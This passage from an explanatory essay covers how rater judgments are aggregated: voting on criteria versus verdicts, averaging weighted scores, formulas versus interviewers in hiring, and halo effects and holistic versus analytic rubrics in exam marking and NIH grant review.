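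Comparing how often the two procedures are right requires assuming that each criterion has a correct answer. The standard model also assumes that every grader judges each criterion correctly with the same probability p and that all these judgments are independent. If p is above 0.5, Condorcet's theorem of 1785 shows that a majority vote on a single question becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A large group that votes on the criteria will therefore nearly always reach the right verdict.

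A vote on the verdict works less well for good answers. A grader passes a good answer only if they judge both criteria correctly, which happens with probability p². This exceeds 0.5 only if p is above √0.5, or about 0.71. If p is between 0.5 and 0.71, the vote becomes almost certain to fail a good answer as the group grows. The table shows the chance of a correct verdict when p is 0.6. The last row assumes half of all answers are accurate and half are safe, independently, so a quarter deserve to pass.

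| | 3 graders, vote on criteria | 3 graders, vote on verdict | 101 graders, vote on criteria | 101 graders, vote on verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | 42% | 30% | 96% | under 1% |
| Only one of the two | 77% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| All answers | 71% | 73% | 98% | 75% |

The model behind these figures comes from *Democracy and Argument*, in which Bovens and Rabinowicz apply it to university departments that vote on whether a colleague's teaching and research are good enough for tenure. They find that in most cases the premise-based procedure is right more often. The conclusion-based procedure can do better when the group is small, its members aren't very reliable and few candidates meet the standard.

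The two-point advantage for three graders in the table isn't a strong recommendation, though, because failing every answer unread would be right 75% of the time. A group that wants to be strict can also require larger majorities on the criteria. If three graders passed an answer only when all of them accepted both criteria, they would be right slightly more than 75% of the time, which is better than either procedure.

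Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, studied a family of intermediate procedures that count votes on the criteria and the verdict together. The reliability p that graders need for a large group to pass a good answer rises with the weight of the verdict, from 0.5 when the verdict has none to 0.62 when it counts as much as each criterion and 0.71 when only the verdict counts. In a simulation with 11 members, votes on the criteria alone also came close to the best result possible for an outsider who had everyone's full record and knew exactly how reliable the members were.

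This is expected under the model's assumptions. When all the judgments are independent and equally reliable, the number of graders who accept each criterion contains all the information in their records about whether the answer is accurate and safe. The count of verdicts shows how the acceptances were spread among the graders. That is information about what the group thinks of the answer, but it adds nothing about whether the answer is accurate and safe.

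### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A group can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose an answer is accurate but dangerous, and most graders judge it safe but inaccurate. The answer rightly fails, but a developer who reads the reasons will check the facts and leave the danger in place. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, give the example of a referee who rejects a paper because she thinks its main argument is invalid. The argument is valid, but the paper has other faults that she missed. An editor who finds this out may stop asking her for reports. Similarly, an unsuitable job applicant may be able to contest a rejection if the committee's reason for it was bad.

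Bovens and Rabinowicz show that if a group wants the right verdict for the right reasons, voting on the criteria never does worse than voting on the verdict. They count the conclusion-based procedure as successful only when most graders are individually right about every criterion. In that case a majority is also right about each criterion, so the premise-based procedure succeeds too. The premise-based procedure can also succeed when most graders are wrong about at least one criterion, because different majorities can be right about different criteria.

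Hartmann and Sprenger object that this comparison is too demanding of the conclusion-based procedure, since it counts as wrong every case in which no single set of judgments has majority support. They replace that procedure with one that adopts whichever complete set of judgments the most graders share. They prove that if p is above 0.5, the premise-based procedure is still better at getting all the judgments right than any other procedure that treats "yes" and "no" on each criterion alike. But its lead over the replacement is often small.

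### When raters don't fit the model

These results depend on each grader judging different criteria independently of one another. List notes that a vote on the criteria always matches a vote on the verdict if each grader is either right about both criteria or wrong about both. The votes would also always match under a halo effect strong enough that each grader's general impression led them to accept on both criteria or reject on both, even if the impressions were wrong.

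The model also assumes that graders are better than chance on every criterion, but they may be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing what. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten criteria. Each of 101 graders has a 70% chance of noticing a problem but only a 30% chance of blaming the right criterion, with the remaining blame spread evenly over the other nine. A majority will almost certainly fail the answer overall, even though a majority vote on each criterion would almost certainly pass it on all ten. In this case, the count of verdicts adds information about the answer.

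Other complications favour voting on the criteria. A pharmacist could judge whether an answer is safe while somebody else checks whether it is complete, even if neither could give an informed verdict on the whole. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study groups where people who judge one criterion are more reliable than people who judge two. They show that the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person judges the criterion correctly, and then derives the verdict from the weighted majorities. If specialists are right 80% of the time and people who judge both criteria are right 60% of the time, a specialist's vote should count about 3.4 times as much.

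Bovens and Rabinowicz mention two weaknesses of the premise-based procedure. First, it invites tactical voting. Grader 2, who thinks the answer is accurate but unsafe, could make sure it fails by also voting against its accuracy. Second, the result can depend on how finely the group divides the question. Suppose an answer counts as safe if it either warns clearly against ibuprofen or firmly refers the user to a pharmacist. One grader accepts only the warning, another accepts only the referral, and a third accepts neither. The group would vote two to one that the answer is safe, but if it voted on the warning and the referral separately, each would fail by two to one. Splitting a rubric into smaller checks can therefore change the group's verdict without any grader changing their mind.

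### Averaging numerical ratings

A group can average its raters' scores on each criterion and then combine the averages, or each rater can combine their own scores into an overall score and the group can average those. A grant panel faces this choice whenever its reviewers score proposals on several criteria. Both methods give the same result if every rater uses the same fixed weights, as in the rubric formulas that developers use in training.

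It does make a difference when raters have their own weights. Suppose two graders rate an answer out of ten for accuracy and tone:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on tone | Accuracy | Tone | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Grader 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |

The mean overall score is 7.8, but applying the average weights to the average ratings gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6, or 6.0. The gap comes from a general fact about averages. For any two lists of numbers, the average of their products equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. (The covariance here is the average product of the deviations from the two means, so we divide by the number of raters, not by one less.) Applying this to each criterion and adding up gives:

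mean overall score = sum over criteria of (mean weight × mean rating) + sum over criteria of cov(weight, rating)

For accuracy, each grader's weight is 0.3 from the mean and their rating is 3 from the mean, both in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. The covariance for tone is also 0.9, and the two add up to the gap of 1.8.

The gap is zero if the graders use the same weights or give the same ratings. It is positive when they tend to give more weight to what they rate highly, and negative when they tend to give more weight to what they rate poorly. If the two graders swapped ratings but kept their weights, both overall scores would fall to 4.2. The average weights and ratings would stay the same, so a reader who has only those averages can't tell a group whose members like the answer from one whose members don't.

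Averaging the criteria can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose both graders give a second answer 7 for accuracy and 7 for tone, and so 7 overall. Both gave the first answer 7.8 overall, so both would choose it in a pairwise preference label. But the second answer wins on the averaged criteria, 7 to 6.

If the developer wants to know how much these two people like the answer, 7.8 is correct by definition, but 6.0 may be closer to the answer's quality by some common standard. The accuracy ratings of 9 and 3 can't both be right, and the overall scores give most weight to the 9 only because the grader who gave it cares more about accuracy.

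### Minimum rules and vetoes

Even when all the raters combine their ratings in the same way, averaging before combining can give a different result from averaging afterward, unless the rule is a weighted sum. Suppose both graders take the lower of their two ratings as the overall score. Each gets 3, so the mean overall score is 3, but the lower of the two average ratings is 6. Under a minimum rule, the mean of the overall scores is never higher than the minimum of the averages, because one rater's high rating can make up for another's low rating in the averages but not in the overall scores.

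The doctrinal paradox is the same effect with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, since an answer that must meet every criterion gets the lowest of its marks. Hartmann and colleagues use this coding for a seven-member city council that will build a harbour only if there is demand for it and it won't harm a marine reserve. Three members think both conditions are met, two think only the first is, and two think only the second is. Each condition therefore averages 5/7, and the verdict averages 3/7. With one half as the threshold, the council approves the harbour if it combines the votes on each condition, but rejects it if it combines the members' verdicts.

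Averaging can also hide a veto. Suppose the overall score is the mean of accuracy and clarity, or 0 if accuracy is below 4. One grader gives 9 for both. The other notices a dangerous error and gives 3 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. Their overall scores are 9 and 0, with a mean of 4.5. Averaging their ratings first gives 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, which doesn't trigger the veto and produces an overall score of 7.5. If the error is real, even 4.5 is too high, and a better rule would let any grader's veto stand until someone had checked it.

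### What a group's totals keep

Each rater's judged overall score preserves how that rater's judgments fit together, including which criteria the rater cared about and whether the same person found every requirement met. The scores can also reflect reasons that no one recorded, and averaging makes these clearer. In the earlier worked example, adding the overall score of one rater who noticed the unrecorded quality u raised the explained share of the variance in true quality to 0.83. Averaging the scores of four such raters with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the share to 0.93. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share.

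Average scores for each criterion show how the group rated that criterion, which a mean overall score can't show. The two graders' 7.8 could also have come from two people who gave 7.8 for everything. With the criterion averages, a developer can see what needs fixing, apply different weights for a different purpose, and include specialists who judged only one criterion.

A developer who keeps every rater's individual form doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of total. If the developer also knows how each rater combines the criteria, they can calculate the 7.8, the 6.0 and the result of either vote from those forms.

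## Interviews and hiring: scores checked against later performance

In hiring, military selection and university admissions, researchers can compare raters' overall scores with how people later perform. This kind of data is needed to tell a rater's insight from prejudice. Researchers usually report a score's *validity*, its correlation with the later outcome.

### Kahneman's army interview

In 1955 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then a lieutenant in the Israeli army, had to design an interview for combat soldiers. Until then, interviewers had talked with each recruit, formed an impression and given a final score. Kahneman had just read the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which left him wary of intuition. He picked six traits, including responsibility, sociability and what he called "masculine pride", and wrote factual questions about each.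 Interviewers had to score each trait before moving on to the next.

Kahneman told the story 68 years later to Annie Duke in a podcast interview, *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. The interviewers hated the new method, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, Kahneman let them close their eyes after completing the six ratings and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be. Performance records a few months later showed that the new interview had clearly predicted better than the old one. Surprisingly, the closing judgment was as valid as the average of the six ratings, and in Kahneman's words "it added new content". The army combined the two in its final score, and he believed that it still did.

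This account is one man's recollection and includes no figures. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982), in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, confirm that the army was still using individual interviews to measure personality decades later. They wanted to save time and staff by replacing the interview with a group questionnaire that predicted success in training at least as well.

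If the closing judgment was as valid as the average, it almost had to add information. Suppose two scores each have a validity of r and correlate at ρ. Either one alone explains r² of the variance in the outcome, and the best combination explains 2r²/(1 + ρ), which is more unless ρ is 1. With a validity of 0.3, for example, each score explains 9%, and the two together explain 10% if they correlate at 0.8 and 12% if they correlate at 0.5.

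But an interviewer's closing judgment can improve on a plain average of the six ratings without adding any information to them. The interviewer may simply know that responsibility matters more than sociability in combat, and give it more weight. To find out whether interviewers noticed more than they recorded, we would have to compare their closing judgments with the formula that best predicts performance from the six ratings.

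*Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) offers a closer comparison. It used a large database of structured interviews and a relevant outcome to test two methods of prediction. One method combined the interviewer's ratings on separate dimensions by a fixed scheme, and the other used the interviewer's global judgment. The fixed scheme predicted the outcome better than the global judgment, but using both was the most accurate.

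The global judgment was therefore the weaker predictor, but it still added information to the computed score. The improvement may have been very small, since a large database makes small improvements detectable. The result also doesn't show where the improvement came from. It could have come from an interaction between the ratings, which the scheme left out.

### Formulas against judges

Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed studies from many fields that compared formulas with human judges. In such reviews, formulas nearly always do as well as judges or better. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, conclude from earlier work that whether a person or an equation combines the information matters more than which kind of judgment or equation is used. They also conclude that people are good at collecting information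 but less good at combining it.

For their own meta-analysis, Kuncel and colleagues gathered 25 samples of workers and students from 17 studies. Each study had used the same information about the same kind of candidate in two ways, once in a formula and once in an expert's or a group's overall judgment. The average correlations with later outcomes were:

| Outcome | Formula | Judges |
|---|---|---|
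| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The judges knew the jobs and organisations, and had often seen more of the candidate's file than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring 30% of its applicants can lose a quarter of its selection system's contribution to the rate of acceptable hires if it relies on judgment instead of a formula.

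Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage. Weights chosen to fit a sample also fit chance patterns in it, so the formula will do worse on new people. One study in the collection fitted a formula to only 35 employees and got a correlation of 0.78 with job performance. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this overfitting. Under their strictest correction, the formulas lost their lead over the judges on two outcomes, though the judges didn't overtake them.

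Overfitting can't explain the whole difference. In eight of the comparisons the formula gave every predictor the same weight, so there were no weights to fit, and it still predicted better than the judges every time. In one sample of 270 people, for instance, the equal-weight formula correlated with job performance at 0.31 and the experts' judgment at 0.20. The judges did better in only one of the 25 comparisons. It involved 38 students, whose teachers' ratings had a validity of 0.74, against 0.54 for the formula.

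Judges lose accuracy partly because they are inconsistent. They may count work history heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, and these changes usually make the prediction worse. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges' predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.55 on average. Formulas that imitated the same judges would have reached 0.64.

An organisation can use its experts' knowledge without this inconsistency by having them set the weights beforehand, preferably averaging across several experts. Kuncel and colleagues recommend this when there are too few past cases to fit a formula. They also dispute the claim that only a human judge can adapt when a job changes, since the main dimensions of managers' performance have stayed much the same for decades and a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat out of date.

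Later performance is an imperfect standard for all of these comparisons. Employers observe it only for people they hired, which usually makes all the correlations look smaller than they would be among applicants. Kuncel and colleagues couldn't correct for this. Much of the job performance data also consists of supervisors' ratings, which are judgments too. If interviewers and supervisors both overrate confident talkers, interviewers' judgments will appear to predict performance better than they do.

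### How the weaker predictor can still help

The noisy rater in the earlier worked example predicted less well than the items but still added information to them. Whether an interviewer's overall score also adds information to an employer's formula that predicts better depends on how closely the score and the formula agree.

The average validities for job performance are 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the judge. The formula alone explains 19.4% of the variance in performance. The table shows the result of putting the two scores on the same scale and combining them with the best possible weights, assuming both validities came from a single group of candidates.

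| Correlation between formula and judge | Variance explained by both | Weight on formula | Weight on judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21.8% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 19.8% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.64 | 19.4% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 20.8% | 0.60 | −0.20 |

At a correlation of 0.64, the judge's validity is what it would be if the judge had repeated the formula's score with some random error, so the judge's score adds no information. At lower correlations, some of the judge's success must come from another source, so the judge's score should get a small positive weight. At 0.80, a judge who repeated the formula's score with random error would have had a higher validity. The judge's departures from the formula must therefore tend to be in the wrong direction, and the best prediction gives the judge's score a negative weight.

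A score can add information and still make a decision worse if the employer gives it too much weight. In the second row of the table, a simple average of the two scores would explain only 17.3% of the variance, less than the formula alone. In the first row, it would explain 19.9%, slightly more than the formula alone. So "formulas beat judges" is a good reason not to let the judge overrule the formula, but it doesn't settle whether to record the judge's score.

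### How much judges know beyond the items

In the lens model, C measures what a judge knows beyond a weighted sum of the items. It averages only 0.05 in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection of studies. For outcomes of average predictability, adding the judge's score to the items would therefore raise the share of variance explained by about a tenth of a percentage point.

That average covers very different tasks, though. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 version draws on 259 task settings from 78 papers, and the published version on 249 settings from 86 papers. In the 2007 data, 208 of the settings were laboratory studies, where the researchers often generated the outcome from the cues they showed participants, so there was usually nothing else for a judge to notice. Many of these experiments reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero, which is reasonable for those tasks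 but lowers the average.

C was higher in settings more like an interview. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their models. C was also higher for experts, averaging 0.17, than for novices, averaging 0.03.

At the average predictability of the experts' tasks, even a C of 0.17 would raise the share of variance explained by only about 1.3 percentage points. This calculation probably understates what the best judges add, because the gain depends on the square of C, and an average near zero can include some judges with high values. It also can't separate the effect of unrecorded reasons from the effect of using recorded ones nonlinearly.

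Business forecasters seem to do much better. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared simple statistical models with managers' intuition in five forecasting situations. A combination of the two always did better than either alone. On average, it explained 0.09 more of the variance than the better of the two, a relative gain of 16%, which implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65. These figures come from cross-validation on cases not used in the fitting.

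Blattberg and Hoch also examined a rule of thumb that weights the model and the manager equally. Equal weights are best when the two forecasts are equally valid, and nobody needs past outcomes to estimate them. With the averages that Kuncel and colleagues found for job performance, this rule would often give the judge too much weight.

The gain is probably large because a manager can know things that aren't in the company's database. A judge in a laboratory who sees the same three cues as the formula has no such advantage. An interviewer who fills in six ratings is in between, because they see the whole candidate but have already put much of what matters into the ratings.

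Some of the facts that a formula misses are rare and decisive. Meehl called these "broken legs", because a broken leg is enough to upset an otherwise good forecast that someone will go out tonight. He argued that if people were good at spotting them, they would predict more accurately than formulas do. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, point out that this argument treats all errors as equally important. An interviewer who avoids one disastrous appointment could be worth having despite several small mistakes elsewhere, but that benefit would barely raise validity, which is averaged over all candidates. Still, Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can tell such cases from false alarms.

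### When an impression does harm

In 1979, a change in the law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students, whom it had earlier rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students and those the school had chosen first did not differ meaningfully in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. The interviewers' impressions had evidently added little to the school's other information.

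Dana and colleagues wanted to know whether an interview could make predictions worse. In their first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's grade average for a particular semester. Before predicting, they saw the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most also made a prediction about a second student, whom they hadn't interviewed.

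Predictions made after an interview correlated with actual grades at 0.31. Predictions made without an interview correlated at 0.61, and the earlier grade average alone would have correlated at 0.65. In effect, the interviewers relied less on earlier grades, which predicted well, and more on the interview, which predicted poorly.

The other correlations allow a rough check of whether the predictions added anything to earlier grades, which a lower validity alone can't settle. Predictions made after an interview correlated with earlier grades at about 0.58, averaged over the versions of the interview. If the predictions had contained nothing useful beyond those grades, their validity should have been about 0.58 × 0.65, or 0.38. Their actual validity was no higher, at 0.31, so there is no sign that the interviewers had learned anything relevant to the outcome.

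In some interviews, the interviewee secretly switched to meaningless answers after a break halfway through, saying yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. The conversations went on much as usual. Interviewers who got these answers rated the interview's usefulness at 3.31 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.00 for truthful yes/no answers and 3.12 for an ordinary conversation, though these differences could easily be due to chance. A rater's confidence in a general impression is therefore weak evidence that the impression contains information.

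The harm to accuracy is less certain. The first experiment had only seven semester averages to predict. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other people, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). Earlier grades also predicted less well this time (0.37).

Dana and colleagues explain the first result by *dilution*, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on relevant ones. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*. They asked 796 people to predict a student's grades from useful information, with or without irrelevant details, such as the student's description of himself as cheerful. The irrelevant details should have made the predictions less extreme, but they found no such effect. Dilution is therefore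 no longer a safe explanation for why an interview would distract people. An interview might still do so in a way that this experiment couldn't detect, because a 20-minute conversation is much more vivid than a sentence in a written profile.

An unreliable impression can also do harm after the interviewer turns it into a score. Scientific American described an experiment by Kausel and colleagues in which hiring managers chose the better of two candidates, using profiles based on real airline employees. All the managers saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. The researchers concluded in their 2016 paper that information from unstructured interviews can hurt hiring decisions. The managers could have ignored the interview score, so any harm came from giving it too much weight.

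Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (2022), in *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, gave people information about candidates either as narrative or as numbers. Participants found the narratives more informative, were more willing to use them and gave them somewhat more weight, but their predictions were no more or less accurate with narratives than with numbers, and they were no more confident.

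Niessen and colleagues also compared numbers that participants had themselves worked out from the narratives with numbers supplied by someone else. Participants gave both the same weight, but they felt more autonomy with their own numbers and were more willing to use them. This suggests that the complaint about robots could be addressed without giving up formulas, by letting interviewers keep control of the ratings while a formula combines them.

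### Leaving the overall judgment until last

Kahneman generally advises dividing a decision into parts, evaluating each part independently, and only then using intuition. He, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend much the same procedure in their 2021 book *Noise*. Some translation evaluators also mark errors before they give a score.

Kahneman told Duke that interviewers tend to form a first impression quickly and spend the rest of the conversation justifying it, so the later answers add very little. He didn't think asking for explicit reasons was enough, because people who have already reached a conclusion produce reasons to support it, and those reasons are of no use to anyone else. The ratings have to come first, and each should depend as little as possible on the others.

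If he is right, delay mainly protects the criterion scores from the halo effect. Its effect on the overall score is harder to predict. An interviewer who has just rated six traits has more information than one who decided in the first two minutes, and will probably make a more valid judgment. But the interviewer may just average the six ratings mentally, which adds nothing to them. Delay could therefore make the overall score more accurate while reducing the information it adds.

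The army's results can't separate these effects, because Kahneman changed several things at once. His interviewers asked about set topics in order, gave separate ratings and delayed their overall judgment, and any of these changes could have produced the improvement. Ganzach and colleagues compared ways of combining information, not the order in which interviewers recorded it. Dana's interviewers didn't rate separate traits.

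The case for rating traits separately and combining the ratings by formula is therefore much stronger than the case for making the ratings and the overall judgment in any particular order. A direct test would randomly assign interviewers to give their overall judgment before or after rating the traits, then compare both the judgments and the ratings with later performance. If delaying the overall judgment works as Kahneman thought, the ratings alone should predict performance better when they come first, even if the overall judgment then adds less to the prediction.

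## Exam marking and peer review: criterion scores beside overall scores

Markers and reviewers for universities, funding agencies and academic conferences score the same piece of work on each criterion and overall. These institutions hold far more of these paired scores than most employers do, and one American funder's records for four years cover more than 120,000 applications. But the records rarely include a later outcome comparable to job performance, so researchers usually can't tell which score is more accurate when the two conflict.

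Researchers can still use the records to see how well the criterion scores predict the overall score, how closely raters agree (*reliability*), and whether a rater's general impression affects the score for each criterion.

With two raters, we can partly test whether the overall score adds information. We subtract the score predicted by each rater's own criterion scores from that rater's overall score. If the two remainders correlate across many essays, both raters are reacting to something the form doesn't record. In the earlier worked example, two raters with independent noise would have remainders of u + e₁ and u + e₂, which correlate at 0.5, while pure noise would give a correlation of zero. But a bias shared by both raters would also give 0.5, so the test can't show whether their shared reaction is insight or prejudice.

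### Halo in essay marks

Criterion scores may correlate because the qualities they measure occur together in the work or because the rater is biased. Students who organise their essays well, for example, often spell well too. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call this real overlap "true halo". "Illusory halo" comes from the rater's bias. The two are hard to separate in ordinary marking data.

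Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, separated them by dividing up the marking. They used 2,000 school essays and six groups of 40 raters at the testing company Pearson. Four groups each scored a single trait: development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as grammar. A fifth group scored all four traits, and a sixth gave one holistic score. Two raters from each group scored each essay, and the researchers added their scores together. The correlations between traits were:

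| Traits | Different raters for each trait | Same raters for all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation is higher when the same people scored everything. The raters' errors are also evidence of halo. In the fifth group, two raters' scores for the same essay correlated at only 0.43 for development and 0.48 for organisation, which implies reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.65 for the sum of two raters' scores. If errors in scoring development had been independent of errors in scoring organisation, the summed scores for the two traits could not have correlated above √(0.60 × 0.65), or 0.62. They correlated at 0.73, so a rater who was too generous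 about an essay's development tended to be too generous about its organisation.

The traits also overlapped heavily without a halo effect. Even when different raters scored each trait, organisation and voice correlated at 0.99 after a correction for noise. Lai and colleagues concluded that the scores distinguish at best two qualities, conventions and everything else, and that even these correlate at 0.85.

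They also tried treating the holistic score as a measure of some further quality, but this didn't improve the fit of their statistical model, so they found no sign that holistic raters had noticed something the four traits missed. This is weak evidence, because holistic raters were told in their rubric to consider the same four traits, and with only one holistic total per essay, the model couldn't separate a further quality from noise.

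### The weights teachers expect and the weights they use

A department at the University of Nottingham used overall marks to find out what its markers valued. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) describes a trial year in which markers gave each essay an overall mark as usual and also rated it from "Fail" to "Excellent" on each criterion. The researchers analysed 3,436 marked exam essays from the second and third years of the degree.

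Beforehand, three experienced lecturers had written down how much they thought each criterion should count. They gave critical thinking the most weight, and gave it more in the third year than in the second.

The researchers then predicted the overall marks from the criterion ratings with a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the essays into groups, choosing the splits that leave the least variation in marks within each group. The researchers used 300 trees and measured a criterion's importance as its share of the total reduction in variation. The method doesn't assume that the criteria's effects on the overall mark simply add up.

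The most important criteria were how well students explained concepts and how well they chose literature. Critical thinking ranked lower, and writing style hardly mattered. The ranking was much the same in both years. In a single tree fitted to each year's essays, the first split was whether the use of literature was at least "Good". Critical reflection on other people's work didn't appear among the first ten splits for third-year essays.

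Students who had asked these lecturers what mattered most could therefore have received misleading advice. But a criterion's importance in a random forest isn't quite the same as the weight markers gave it. If nearly all the essays had received the same rating for critical reflection, that rating couldn't have helped to predict marks, however much the markers valued critical reflection. Several criteria were also strongly correlated, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

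Like the teacher's marks in the earlier example with two essays, the marks revealed weights that nobody had written down and that the department's own staff had guessed wrongly. This is information about the markers, and it doesn't show whether their weights were better than the lecturers'. The department later replaced overall judgment with a formula, and the analysis helped persuade markers that the formula would reflect their existing practice.

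### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler would expect any such formula to give some essays the wrong grade. He argues that even if markers made no errors, a formula and an overall judgment would disagree about many pieces of work. One reason, covered earlier, is that people don't combine criteria by adding them up. A better formula could in principle fix that. The other reason is that the list of criteria is incomplete, and no formula can supply what it omits.

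Sometimes a marker can name a quality that turns out to be crucial to an essay but isn't on the list of criteria the teacher gave to students. The marker then has a dilemma, because publishing a fixed list amounts to promising that nothing else will count. Markers who adjust the criterion scores to fit their general impression are reluctant to tell colleagues. In other cases the marker can't name the quality. Sadler thinks some criteria are *tacit*, meaning that people can learn to recognise them through experience but can't put them into words.

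Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is complete. A list passes only if nobody could find clearly outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but isn't very good. Few lists for essays would pass. But deciding which essays are outstanding is itself an overall judgment, so when a list fails, a sceptic could say that the marker's impression was wrong and the list was right.

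Sadler developed his account of markers' behaviour in conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often overall grades disagree with criterion-based ones. His account is a good reason to think that overall marks can contain information missing from the criterion scores, but it doesn't show how much.

### The reply from reliability

Defenders of criteria reply that overall marks are too inconsistent to be worth much. Random error does limit how closely a score can correlate with any outside target, since the correlation can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two markers' overall marks correlate at 0.5, neither marker's marks can correlate with the essays' true quality at more than 0.71.

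The evidence that criteria produce better agreement is mixed. The Nottingham researchers reviewed earlier studies and found that some favoured overall marking and others favoured criteria. *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* covers 325 medical students' research projects. Markers' scores differed by an average of 6.63 points with holistic rubrics and 3.46 with analytic ones. However, the school used holistic rubrics from 2016 to 2018 and analytic ones from 2019 to 2021. The average difference had already fallen from 8.04 to 5.60 before the change and was 5.04 in the first year after it, so markers may have been getting more consistent anyway.

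Experiments avoid this problem. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, tested criterion ratings, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had refused to adopt on the grounds that nobody had tried them on scientific material. Some people at scientific conventions gave each talk one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria. The criterion ratings produced higher agreement in four of six sessions, significantly so in three, and also when the researchers combined all the sessions. They also produced higher agreement in a second experiment, with posters, but not significantly.

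Some of this advantage is arithmetic, because combining five ratings cancels part of the noise in each, unless the halo effect has given them all the same error. Sadler adds that many different combinations of scores produce a middling total, so two markers can agree on the total while disagreeing about every criterion. That agreement does little to help a student who wants to know what to improve.

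Scores can also be reliable without being valid, since two people who graded essays by counting the words would agree perfectly. And an overall score can be less reliable than a total and still add information to it, as the noisy rater in the worked example showed.

### Checklists and global ratings in clinical exams

Medical schools test practical skills by having examiners watch students deal with patients, who are often actors. The examiner may tick off a list of specific actions, such as asking about allergies, or give a global rating of the whole performance. Critics often object that checklists reward thoroughness more than skill. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges and colleagues raised the concern that an experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis with fewer questions and so earn fewer ticks.

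*Holistic rubric vs. analytic rubric for measuring clinical performance levels* compares three records of medical students' performance in two exams: a holistic score, analytic rubric scores and a checklist score. The first two together explained 59% of the variance in checklist scores in one exam, with 488 results, and 52% in the other, with 291. The published regression coefficients allow us to work out what each would have explained alone:

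| Share of variance in checklist scores | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic scores alone | 49% | 38% |
| Holistic score alone | 57% | 47% |
| Both | 59% | 52% |

The holistic score therefore added 10 and 14 percentage points to the analytic scores, while the analytic scores added much less to the holistic one. The holistic score's gains are large compared with those in the hiring studies. But the target here is another score for the same performance, and an examiner who filled in more than one of the forms could have carried the same impression from one to the next. The critics of checklists also doubt that a high checklist score is the right thing to predict. A stronger test would predict something outside the exam, such as how well the students later treat patients.

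### How NIH reviewers reach an overall score

NIH, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, began collecting criterion scores in the 2010 fiscal year. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria. The panel discussed the stronger applications, and each member then used their judgment to give an overall impact score. NIH averaged these scores and multiplied the result by ten, so final scores ran from 10 to 90.

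Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013. Panels had discussed 71,651 of them. The last column below shows how much the overall score changed with each point on a criterion when the other criterion scores stayed the same.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Points of overall score per point |
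|---|---|---|
| Approach (the methods) | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 |
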